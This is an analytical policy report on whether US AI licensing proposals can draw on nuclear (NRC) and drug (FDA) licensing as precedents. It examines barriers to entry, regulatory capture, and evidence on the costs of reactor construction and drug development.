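# Nuclear and drug licensing as precedents in the argument over AI licences and barriers to entry

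## Who compares AI licensing with nuclear and drug licensing, and what do they want to show?

Since 2023 politicians, company executives and researchers in the United States have argued over whether developers should need the government's permission to release advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. The argument mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The country has no tradition of licensing software, so both sides draw on other industries. They often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which new drugs may be sold. Supporters of AI licences cite the two agencies as proof that a government can license a dangerous technology for safety, while opponents cite them as proof that licensing stalls an industry and shields its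 largest firms from competition.

### What the two agencies license

Congress established the NRC as an independent regulator in 1974, and the White House has reduced its independence since 2025, according to *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. A company normally needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor, load it with fuel and turn it on. It can also seek design certification, which approves a reactor design separately from permission to build at a given site. Operating licences expire but can be renewed. In April 2026 the NRC announced a second 20-year renewal for a reactor in South Carolina, which may now run until 2050, and called the review its fastest ever (NRC, 2026). The push for speed is recent, and in May 2025 President Trump issued orders meant to let companies build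 and start small reactors without the usual licensing process, as The New Republic reported.

In arguments about AI, "the FDA" nearly always means the agency's approval of new drugs, though it also oversees food, medical devices and much else. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes the two disasters that led to the approval procedure. After elixir sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, killed more than a hundred people, a 1938 law required manufacturers to apply to the FDA with proof of a drug's safety before marketing it. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress added a requirement to show that a drug works. The company runs the trials and agrees with FDA staff on the "end points", the measured outcomes that will count as success. The agency then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks.

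Licensing forbids an activity or product until a government body permits it. Approval regulation is a type of licensing in which the firm must first run required tests. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a combination of "experimental minima" and a licence that depends wholly or partly on the experiments. Drug approval fits this description closely, but nuclear licensing fits it less well because the NRC has to judge a plant largely from engineering analysis, before anyone has built it. People who call for "NRC-style" or "FDA-style" rules for AI often use the two terms interchangeably, though the rules would require different things of a developer.

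Three terms from economics help explain the critics' case. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that makes it harder for a new firm to enter a market than for existing firms, the incumbents, to stay in it. If a licence costs every applicant $100 million in tests and paperwork, a firm with yearly sales of $10 billion spends one per cent of its sales on it, while a newcomer with sales of $100 million spends all of them. This barrier exists even if nobody has behaved badly. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Raising rivals' costs means gaining an advantage by supporting rules that burden competitors more than oneself. A firm can do that even when the regulator is honest, so evidence of one of these problems is not necessarily evidence of the others.

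### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The comparison reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier; Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

In testimony reprinted by the AI Now Institute, Altman proposed that a new agency should license every AI project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release (whether it can copy itself, for example), and audits by independent experts. When a senator suggested the NRC as a model, Altman called it "a great analogy", though his tests before release make the plan look more like drug approval than nuclear licensing.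 The tests also resemble what OpenAI was already doing. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before making it public. A firm might propose making its own habits compulsory to raise its rivals' costs or because it sincerely thought them necessary, and it is impossible to tell from the testimony which was the case here.

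Marcus wanted the government to license AI much as the FDA approves drugs. The same afternoon, he also raised the best-known objection to licensing, warning that a few big companies might capture the regulator, since they could afford to comply with complex rules that would keep smaller start-ups out. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than license the technology. She pointed out that existing law already covers many of the harms at issue. A company that discriminates in hiring, for example, is liable whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

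Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried that a few incumbents would control AI. Altman agreed that very few companies could afford to train such models, but he saw an advantage in this because the new agency would have only a few firms to watch.

Ronald Bailey reported these exchanges the same day in *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, and called the idea terrible. He argued that the NRC had regulated nuclear power "to near death", which increased air pollution and greenhouse gas emissions. He also argued that the FDA's delays cause more deaths than approving drugs quickly and withdrawing the bad ones later would. He thought an AI agency modelled on either one would withhold large benefits and add very little safety.

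Two years later Altman had moved a long way towards Bailey's position. On 8 May 2025 he told another Senate committee that staying ahead of China would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S. …*, noted the contrast with his 2023 proposal and how little he now spoke of safety. The reversal is weak evidence against the theory that licensing benefits the leading firm. The leading firm stopped asking for it, but the 2025 hearing was about competition with China, and a company may drop a request simply because nobody in power wants to grant it.

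### The case for the precedents

Supporters rarely set out their argument in full, but it comes to something like this:

1. Some products can do serious harm that is hard to undo, so proof of safety should come before the sale.
2. The developer should have to supply the proof. Otherwise the public and the enforcement agencies have to discover the harm for themselves.
3. Much of the evidence about a product exists only because a regulator demands it as the price of entering the market.

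A government should require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration show that it can run such a system.

The AI Now Institute offers the most detailed support for these premises. It argues that US law mostly reaches AI products only after a journalist, a whistleblower or an outside auditor has exposed some harm. This leaves the hardest work to the people with the least money, and it often comes too late to repair the harm. Fines change little, since a rich technology firm can budget for them. The FDA is strongest before a drug goes on sale, because a company that fails to satisfy it cannot market the drug at all. Afterwards the agency can still monitor the drug and use recalls, but it has much less power and a much weaker record of success.

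The premise about evidence is the least obvious of the three. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised the institute, has written that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until there was an agency to make companies find out. On this view, the FDA mainly produces knowledge, and safety follows from it. The institute contrasts this with "red teaming", in which AI companies hire or invite people to attack their models. The company chooses the methods and the measures of success, and it tests only for dangers, not for whether the product does what its seller promises.

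Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the more general argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in a passage that the AI Now Institute also reprints. They suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one, arguing that such requirements are common in high-risk industries such as air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They also cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported pre-approval of certain AI systems by a regulator similar to the FDA. This evidence shows that governments normally use licensing and that the public is not strongly opposed to it, but not whether licensing worked well in those industries.

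The institute's own support is cautious. It does not endorse a new AI agency, and it calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. It also objects to the FDA funding its reviews with fees from the companies under review, because that gives the industry leverage. So one can accept all three premises and still expect some of the damage that the critics predict.

### The case against

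The critics' argument has a similar shape:

1. Approval takes time, and people who would have benefited from a product suffer while they wait for it.
2. Much of the cost of approval is fixed, so large firms can bear it and small ones cannot.
3. A regulator that oversees a single industry tends to end up serving that industry's incumbents.

Therefore licences for AI would slow a useful technology and protect the companies that already lead it, for little gain in safety.

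The lawyer Neil Chilson warns about regulatory delay in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026). His main example is the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after patients in Europe could get it. He attributes thousands of deaths a year to delays with this and related drugs. He argues that officials have an incentive to delay because the public blames them for a drug that kills, but hardly ever for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. An AI regulator would presumably have the same incentive. Chilson also compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model typically stays current.

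That comparison overstates the delay caused by regulation, because the 10 to 15 years run from the discovery of a compound to its registration and include laboratory work that a company would have to do even without a regulator. Bailey's figure of 12 to 15 years in Reason has the same problem. But even a six-month review, about as long as OpenAI's voluntary one for GPT-4, would use up a large part of a 15-month commercial life if it came on top of the company's own testing.

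Chilson argues briefly that big firms can bear the fixed costs of licensing because, unlike start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers (who publish their models for anyone to use), they can hire lawyers and compliance staff and survive a late launch. He cites the drug industry, where mainly large companies go through FDA approval, as an existing example. This pattern gives his argument some support, but clinical trials are expensive in themselves, and a small firm may sell its drug to a large one for reasons unrelated to paperwork.

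R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), an earlier piece by Chilson and the policy analyst Adam Thierer, gives the fullest version of the argument from capture. They hold that every agency drifts towards capture, and that regulators of a single industry are the most exposed because agency and industry both want to avoid disruption. Incumbents who help to write the first rules would, they argue, profit from "raising rivals' regulatory costs". They assert the tendency to capture as a general law and give no case in which it happened. They also see a problem specific to AI, which is that an agency with authority over every use of a general-purpose technology would need expertise in every field, including transport, policing and music, and would become a regulator of the whole economy.

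Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the most influential person making the nuclear comparison. On the Huberman Lab podcast, in an episode titled *Marc Andreessen* (2023), he said that President Nixon planned in 1971 to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 1980 under the name Project Independence, but also created the NRC, which "did not authorize a new nuclear plant in the U.S. for 40 years". Andreessen attributes this to the precautionary principle, the demand that inventors prove a technology harmless before they release it. No engineer can prove that a reactor will never melt down, and he complained that people in Washington were now asking for the same impossible proof about AI. In a March 2024 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, which a16z published as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), he said that America ought to build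 the thousand plants but that the NRC "guarantees that won't happen". According to the a16z transcript, he also recommended that governments regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone, which is close to what Montgomery wanted.

Some of Andreessen's history is wrong. Nixon announced Project Independence in late 1973, during the oil crisis, and Gerald Ford signed the law that created the NRC the following year. The "40 years" is roughly right only for permission to begin a new plant, since the NRC kept licensing reactors already under construction. His claim about what caused the stall matters more, and his own firm, a16z, is more careful about it. On a page about nuclear power, a16z writes that the stall has "complex reasons" and that success in the field depends mostly on project management, financing and policy. Techdirt's *DOGE Goes Nuclear* names Andreessen and Peter Thiel,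 both venture capitalists with investments of their own, as the most powerful people blaming the regulator, and notes that other experts blame the economics of financing such projects and uncertainty over nuclear fuel.

### The stall as an encouraging example

A smaller group accepts Andreessen's account of what happened to nuclear power but draws the opposite lesson. They argue that if rules could halt a powerful industry, governments can slow a technology that frightens them, so people who want to pause AI need not give up hope.

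AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) uses nuclear licensing to dispute some writers' view that only a worldwide police state could hold AI back for long. It asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no new nuclear plant would be built in the United States until 2023. Officials had recently expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener might well guess that there had been a war, an economic collapse or a police state. According to AI Impacts, the NRC kept tightening its rules until new plants were no longer profitable, and the rest of society carried on. The post also argues that AI is in some ways easier to control than other technologies, because training a leading model takes a great deal of trackable computing hardware and only a few companies can make the most advanced parts.

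In a footnote, AI Impacts acknowledges that the dates in its post make the story look stronger than it is. They run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and a third plant, begun in 1973, was finished in 2016. The larger weakness is that AI Impacts' argument, like Andreessen's, depends on regulation having been the main cause of the stall.

Some supporters of nuclear power object to this comparison. They agree that regulation did real damage, above all when rules changed while a plant was half built. But they think the account given in AI debates leaves out the electricity market, the supply of finance and the loss of suppliers and skilled workers. Taken literally, the analogy leads to the strange forecast that new rules would interrupt large training runs midway, until AI could no longer compete with human labour and the people who knew how to build it had left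 the field. Vaccine trials might be a better example of rules holding back progress, since medicine depends less than nuclear construction on a continuous series of projects.

### The dispute in 2026

Until the spring of 2026, the comparison was made mainly by people outside government. That changed after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reports that by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the federal government a formal role in vetting new models before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models with similar risks should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (*White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The risks described in that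 article are attacks on business and government networks, a narrower concern than those raised in 2023, although the analogy with drug approval is very broad.

The administration quickly backed away. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, promised to empower innovators and "not bureaucracy", which Chilson reads as a quiet correction of Hassett. On 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony, Trump postponed signing the order and told reporters that he disliked parts of it (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The firmest rejection came on 3 July from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI whose departure Dawn had reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Krishnan ready to leave White House* (2026). "There will not be an FDA for AI," Krishnan told the Financial Times, as summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said an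 agency that obliged developers to hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model would throw "sand in the gears". Only weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so it was already blocking particular models while refusing to set up a licensing system.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval process for AI on a podcast released on 6 October (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He had heard the proposal at a closed briefing for US senators, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (*Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). Hinton argued that nobody can simply invent a drug and sell it. The company has to convince the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars, and he thinks AI should face at least that much, according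 to another Chinese site, 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

Critics cite costs of that size as the reason to avoid the FDA's model, because companies must pay them to enter the market. Hinton cites the billion dollars in the model's favour, as a measure of how thoroughly a company has to check its product. The same trial produces knowledge about a drug and keeps out firms that cannot pay for it, so the total cost alone does not favour either side. It would help to know how much of the money buys information that patients and doctors need, and how much the companies would have spent anyway.

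Much of the quarrel is about values, such as how many lost benefits a given reduction in risk is worth. But the use of the NRC and FDA as precedents also rests on factual claims that research can test:

- Licensing caused the nuclear stall. Andreessen and AI Impacts both need this to be true, and it has to hold up against explanations from finance, demand for electricity and bad management.
- FDA approval drives the cost of developing drugs. Here the difficulty is to separate what the agency requires from what it costs to find out whether a drug works.
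- Both systems favoured large firms. To support this claim, the evidence has to show that licensing kept small firms out, and that the sheer expense of a reactor or a clinical trial would not have done so by itself.

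## What did licensing do to nuclear power's costs, new plants and new firms?

A regulator can stall an industry by refusing to license new plants or by making them too expensive to build. The NRC has licensed far more reactors this century than companies have built, so refusals explain little of the American stall. The more serious criticism is that regulation made plants too expensive. It is partly to blame for their cost, but estimates of its share depend on what each study counts.

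### How a reactor gets its licences

Under Part 50, the older of the two main procedures, a company obtains a construction permit, builds the plant, and then needs an operating licence before it can load fuel. It can start building before the design is finished, but *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) points out that the NRC might approve construction and then demand changes to a finished plant. Part 52, which dates from around 1990, therefore offers a combined licence for building and operating. The applicant has to present a complete design, and can save time by choosing a design the NRC has already certified and a site it has already approved.

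The combined licence had its own drawback. The builders of Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the first reactors to use it, found they needed 180 small design changes and had to take each one through the NRC's amendment process. The newest projects have gone back to applying for a construction permit first.

Applicants pay for these reviews. In 1990 Congress told the NRC to recover at least 90 per cent of its budget from the companies it serves. The agency bills them by the staff hour, so a design that raises more questions costs more to review.

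### Did the NRC stop new plants?

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated and promoted nuclear power. It could be lax as a regulator. In 1956 it let construction begin on Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although its advisers said they had too little information to call the plant safe. Two fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing radiation.

Licensing slowed before the NRC existed. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues, because applications grew much faster than the AEC's staff. A court then ordered an environmental review for every plant, which added about two years to pending cases. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress made the new NRC responsible for regulating safety and a separate agency responsible for promoting nuclear power.

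Nuclear power's decline began before its best-known turning point, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Utilities had placed no new orders since 1978. They had begun cancelling plants in large numbers in the late 1970s, as Brian Potter, who writes about construction, notes in IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). After the accident, the NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980, stationed two inspectors at every plant and tightened its requirements. Earlier regulation could still have started the decline, as the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction had grown from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

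Slower growth in electricity demand, rising wages and trouble with financing also hurt nuclear power in these years, according to Longstreth and colleagues. A utility that had ordered a reactor to meet demand that never came had a good reason to cancel it under any licensing rules. High interest rates also made delay very expensive. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, six years passed between the construction permit and the operating licence for Unit 1, and thirteen years for Unit 2. If the owners had borrowed at 10 per cent, each dollar borrowed at the start would have grown to $1.77 by the time Unit 1 could operate, and to $3.45 for Unit 2. Delay adds more to the cost when interest rates are high, so the cost can't be divided neatly between regulation and finance.

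Between 2000 and 2010, utilities applied to build 28 reactors. The NRC completed its reviews of eight combined licences covering 14 of them, according to its *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). Only two, Vogtle 3 and 4, have produced power. They cost over $16 billion more than estimated and were seven years late, according to the Rhodium Group. Work on two more, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, stopped after their designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The companies licensed to build the other ten never started. The 2008 recession had slowed growth in electricity demand, and shale gas had made electricity cheap.

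It is a weak defence of Andreessen's view to say that the utilities held back in this period because the NRC's rules made reactors too expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculated that even a plant costing 65 per cent less to build than Vogtle would produce more expensive electricity than a gas plant, unless the government taxed carbon. But this calculation cannot explain why orders first dried up in the 1970s, before cheap shale gas existed.

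### What made the plants so expensive?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), which compared the construction costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a new plant more than doubled. Even standard designs became more expensive as more were built, although repetition usually makes a product cheaper. The first plant was the cheapest for three of the four designs the paper examined.

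They then broke down the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in its cost. Indirect costs are not necessarily caused by regulation, though writers who blame regulation often cite this figure. A company may hire another supervisor to satisfy an inspector, or because two crews keep getting in each other's way.

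Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the effect of safety rules on the cost of one part of a plant, the containment building, which is the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of that rise to safety staff and quality checks interfering with the work, and another 30 per cent to research and development, including a redesign partly aimed at safety. They attribute most of the rest to worsening performance on site that no rule had directly required. The building's materials and labour made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. Potter nevertheless applies the 30 per cent to plants as a whole, which the study does not support.

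Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that construction workers installed per hour fell by 40 per cent, and the amount of concrete fell by half. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.

Potter thinks that regulation caused much of this too. If a new rule requires moving a pipe after workers have installed the beam it must pass through, engineers have to redesign one or the other while the crews wait. He cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176 per cent rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation, though most of that period came before the years that Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down. In a survey from the same year, workers reported losing 11 hours a week for lack of materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Rule changes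 would most directly increase the redone work, which was the smallest of these losses. Potter replies that constant changes made the whole site impossible to coordinate. That is plausible, but the survey cannot show how many of the lost hours a competent manager would have saved.

Reactor costs in other countries offer a partial test of whether licensing made American plants more expensive. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses data published by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus in 2016 to argue that the American increase was a policy choice. Costs rose only modestly across France's first large series of reactors, and in South Korea they fell by about 40 per cent from the first reactor to the most recent. Both countries regulate reactor safety, so licensing in itself cannot fully explain the American increase. Both also had a single state-owned utility that built the same design repeatedly,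 while four American vendors sold dozens of designs.

The 2016 study's Korean figures come from the utility, without an independent audit. Its costs also exclude interest, so they omit much of the expense caused by delays. Arnulf Grubler had earlier concluded from the French and American records that reactors become more complex and expensive as the technology develops, whatever the policy. In 2017 he, Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman published a reply disputing the study's choice of data.

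Pielke reports that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards cost 2.8 times as much, at the median, as those finished before it. The accident and the new rules do not account for the whole gap, because a project already in trouble in 1979 was more likely to be unfinished. Costs had also been rising for years before the accident, by 190 per cent among 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before it, according to the Cato Institute.

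In the newest study, *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026), Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues compare two model plants of the same type entering service in 1987, one with a typical construction history and one based on the best-run projects. The typical plant cost $2.5 billion before interest and took 98 months, while the better one cost $1.5 billion and took 72. Forsyth and colleagues attribute 41 per cent of the extra cost, including interest, to design and management and 22 per cent to the regulator. The exact shares depend on assumptions about how competent the contractors were. A larger limitation is that both plants faced the rules of 1987, so the comparison leaves out anything those rules added to both.

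The estimates of 22, 30 and 176 per cent measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The evidence is strongest against rules that change during construction and much weaker against the requirement to hold a licence. The gap between the two model plants also suggests that good management could avoid much of the cost under the same regulator.

### What does it cost a new firm to enter?

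A firm with a new reactor design has to pay for certification years before it sells anything. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for six certifications. At the fiscal 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that is about $57 million, with a range of $34 million to $82 million. Meetings before the application cost extra. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing its application.

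Most of the difference is the cost of designing the reactor, testing it, analysing how it would behave in an accident, and writing all of this up for the agency. A careful developer would have spent much of that money anyway, both to find problems and because a utility is unlikely to buy an untested reactor. The NRC recounts that when NuScale applied in 2016, it had not finished designing its pipes or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system. Tests during the 42-month review led to a redesign of the valve system. The review also dealt with the possibility that boron, which damps the nuclear reaction, could shift and allow the reaction to restart.

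Some of the expense is harder to justify. NuScale complained that the burden grew from one applicant to the next without anyone asking whether the staff's new demands improved safety. It wanted a formal appeals process, which the NRC staff rejected as unnecessary. Waiting also costs money. If investors expected a 10 per cent annual return, a 42-month wait on $500 million would cost them almost $200 million, more than three times the average fee. This overstates the cost of the review, because NuScale was still doing some of its engineering during that time.

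Some people also confused developing a reactor with licensing it when they read an $800 million figure in a Department of Energy presentation as the price of the NRC's approval. Bradford replied for the agency in 2015, in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, that most of that sum was the designer's own development and testing, and that recent applicants had paid $50 million to $75 million in fees to certify large reactors. She added that one developer of small reactors had spent $300 million, of which only $4 million went to the NRC. That example understates the NRC's share, because the company had not yet reached the formal review, when the agency bills most of its fees.

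Rod Adams, who had founded a reactor company that failed, raised a better objection in a comment on Bradford's post. The NRC knew conventional water-cooled reactors well, he wrote, but a firm with another technology would have to pay the agency's hourly rate while it taught the staff how its reactor worked. He put the price of a class for 20 regulators at $5,600 an hour. This is a barrier to entry in the strict sense, because the firms that came first with conventional designs do not have to pay to teach the staff again.

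For a company building a plant, by contrast, the fees are a very small share of the cost. An average design certification, site permit and combined licence would together cost about $102 million at the 2024 rate, including the NRC's contractors, or 0.3 per cent of the roughly $35 billion spent on Vogtle 3 and 4. Fees may discourage a start-up from designing a reactor, but they cannot explain why a utility with a licence does not build one.

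Four vendors supplied the American reactor fleet, and that number fell. Westinghouse absorbed Combustion Engineering's nuclear business, Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors, and General Electric partnered with Hitachi. Decades without orders would have reduced the number of suppliers under any rules, so the decline alone does not show that licensing protected the survivors.

An approved design is still an asset. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, received a permit in September 2026 to build a GE Vernova Hitachi reactor at Clinch River, and said that later applicants with the same design would face lower barriers (World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026)). Clay Sell, chief executive of the reactor developer X-energy, said in November that a permit for its design would give customers "greater confidence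 in the regulatory process" (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026)). Competitors with different reactors still have to earn that confidence by getting permits for their own designs.

There is less evidence that established firms used the rules to raise their rivals' costs. The industry has mostly pressed for lighter regulation. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wants to keep the requirement that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" for existing plants but drop it for new reactors, which would help new firms. The evidence that the industry captured the NRC is also mixed. In the 1990s, utilities accused its inspectors of punishing them for minor problems, while congressional auditors criticised the agency for tolerating declining safety at some plants.

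### How much safety did the money buy?

Some rules followed real failures. The NRC wrote new fire standards after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned the cables of several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. Other rules guard against events that may never happen. Since 2009, new designs have had to withstand the impact of a large airliner, which adds considerably to the cost of the containment building. The Cato Institute reports that more expensive reactors have generally been safer by some measures, but that nobody knows whether the extra safety was worth the price.

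Even a good estimate of the accidents prevented would omit deaths from the air pollution of coal plants built instead of reactors. Coal is much more dangerous than nuclear power because of that pollution, so a rule that made reactors safer could still increase total deaths if it made a utility choose coal. How often that happened depends on how many nuclear plants regulation stopped, which the cost studies cannot show.

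### The reforms since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. The act directed the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily and cut the hourly fee for applicants with advanced reactors. At the reduced rate of $148 an hour, an average design certification would cost about $27 million instead of $57 million. One of President Trump's executive orders of May 2025 gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations and required deadlines for its decisions. In March 2026 the NRC published the final version of Part 53, a third licensing route meant for advanced designs. In July it proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules, along with a replacement for the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard.

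Longstreth and colleagues favour faster licensing, but they share some of the AI Now Institute's concern about the agency's loss of independence. They point out that the AEC lost the public's trust by promoting the industry it regulated, and that a start-up close to bankruptcy has a reason to take risks with a demonstration reactor. They also warn that an agency with tight deadlines and too few staff may delay the formal start of a review. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly*, legal scholars David Adelman and colleagues blame delays less on environmental review than on thin staffing, the applicants themselves and confusion between agencies.

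Reviews have become faster. The NRC took 14 months to review the Clinch River project, four months less than planned, and 18 months to review X-energy's reactors, which would supply a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The Texas permit was the third for an advanced reactor in 2026, according to the NRC (2026). Venture capital investment in nuclear companies also reached a record in 2025, and most developers of new reactors are now small start-ups. But investors might have returned even without the reforms, since demand for electricity is rising quickly, partly because of data centres, and the government is helping to pay for demonstration plants, including X-energy's.

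The two permits also provide little evidence about whether a small firm can enter on its own, because TVA's project has an established vendor and X-energy has Dow as its partner. Neither project has a construction date. TVA is still negotiating over who will bear the cost of a first-of-its-kind plant. Dow, which would also need an operating licence, expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027.

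## What did FDA approval do to drug costs, innovation and the size of firms?

The human trials that the FDA requires are the largest expense in developing a successful drug, so the cost of the rules is harder to separate from the cost of the product than in nuclear power. The best estimate is that a 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug over the following decade. Small companies suffered most, although there is little evidence that large ones had captured the agency.

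### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company with a promising compound tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* describes the phases of these trials. Phase 1 checks the drug's safety in 100 people or fewer, usually healthy volunteers. In phase 2 the company gives the drug to between 100 and 500 patients, and in phase 3 usually to thousands, to find out whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If the results are good, the company applies for approval.

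Developing a drug takes just under ten years on average from the first animal tests, according to figures in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024). The FDA's review of the application accounts for 16 months of that. Only 8.5 per cent of the compounds that enter animal testing reach the market. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share, and only 36 per cent of drugs go on from it to phase 3.

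Under the 1938 law that followed the sulfanilamide deaths, a drug was approved automatically unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. Thalidomide injured mostly European children because the FDA had not approved it, and the agency's caution helped persuade Congress to give it more power in 1962. The new law required proof that a drug works, ended automatic approval, and gave the FDA authority over human trials and over what companies could claim in advertisements.

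### What does a billion dollars pay for?

Hinton's figure of a billion dollars for satisfying the FDA is within the range of published estimates, but those estimates measure the cost of developing a drug, and approval is only part of that. Simoens and Huys (2021), in *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found estimates from $944 million to $2.8 billion per drug.

Sertkaya and colleagues find that a company spends an average of $173 million in cash on a drug that succeeds. About $12 million goes on laboratory and animal tests, $117 million on human trials, $2.6 million on the FDA's review, and the remaining $41 million or so on studies done after approval.

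Sertkaya and colleagues then add the cost of failures by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. Phase 1 costs $7.1 million, and one in eight drugs that enter it reaches the market, so phase 1 adds about $57 million to the cost of each approved drug. With failures included, the total rises to $516 million.

Finally, they add the return investors forgo while waiting, which gives the capitalised cost. They assume 11 per cent a year, so a dollar spent at the start of animal testing grows to almost $2.80 by approval. This raises the total to $879 million, about five times the cash spent on the successful drug.

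The other three leading estimates also include failures and forgone returns. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used confidential figures from ten large companies. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, Wouters and colleagues (2020) used public reports, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) produced the newest of the four estimates, which the research organisation RAND published in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*. They divided companies' entire research spending by the months patients spent in their trials, and applied the resulting rate to each new drug.

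| Study | What it covers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 products from 10 large firms | not given here | about $2.8 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 of the 355 drugs approved in 2009–2018 | $985 million | $1.34 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | average costs from trial contracts, 2000–2018 | not given here | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 drugs approved in 2019 | $708 million | $1.31 billion |

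Differences between the samples explain some of the spread in the estimates. Nobody outside the ten companies can check the figures behind the highest estimate, while Wouters and colleagues could include only drugs whose costs were public. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development* suggests that large firms may also have more expensive trials. Mulcahy and colleagues found that large firms' trials cost less per patient per month, so if these firms do spend more per drug, it is probably because they run bigger trials or have more failures.

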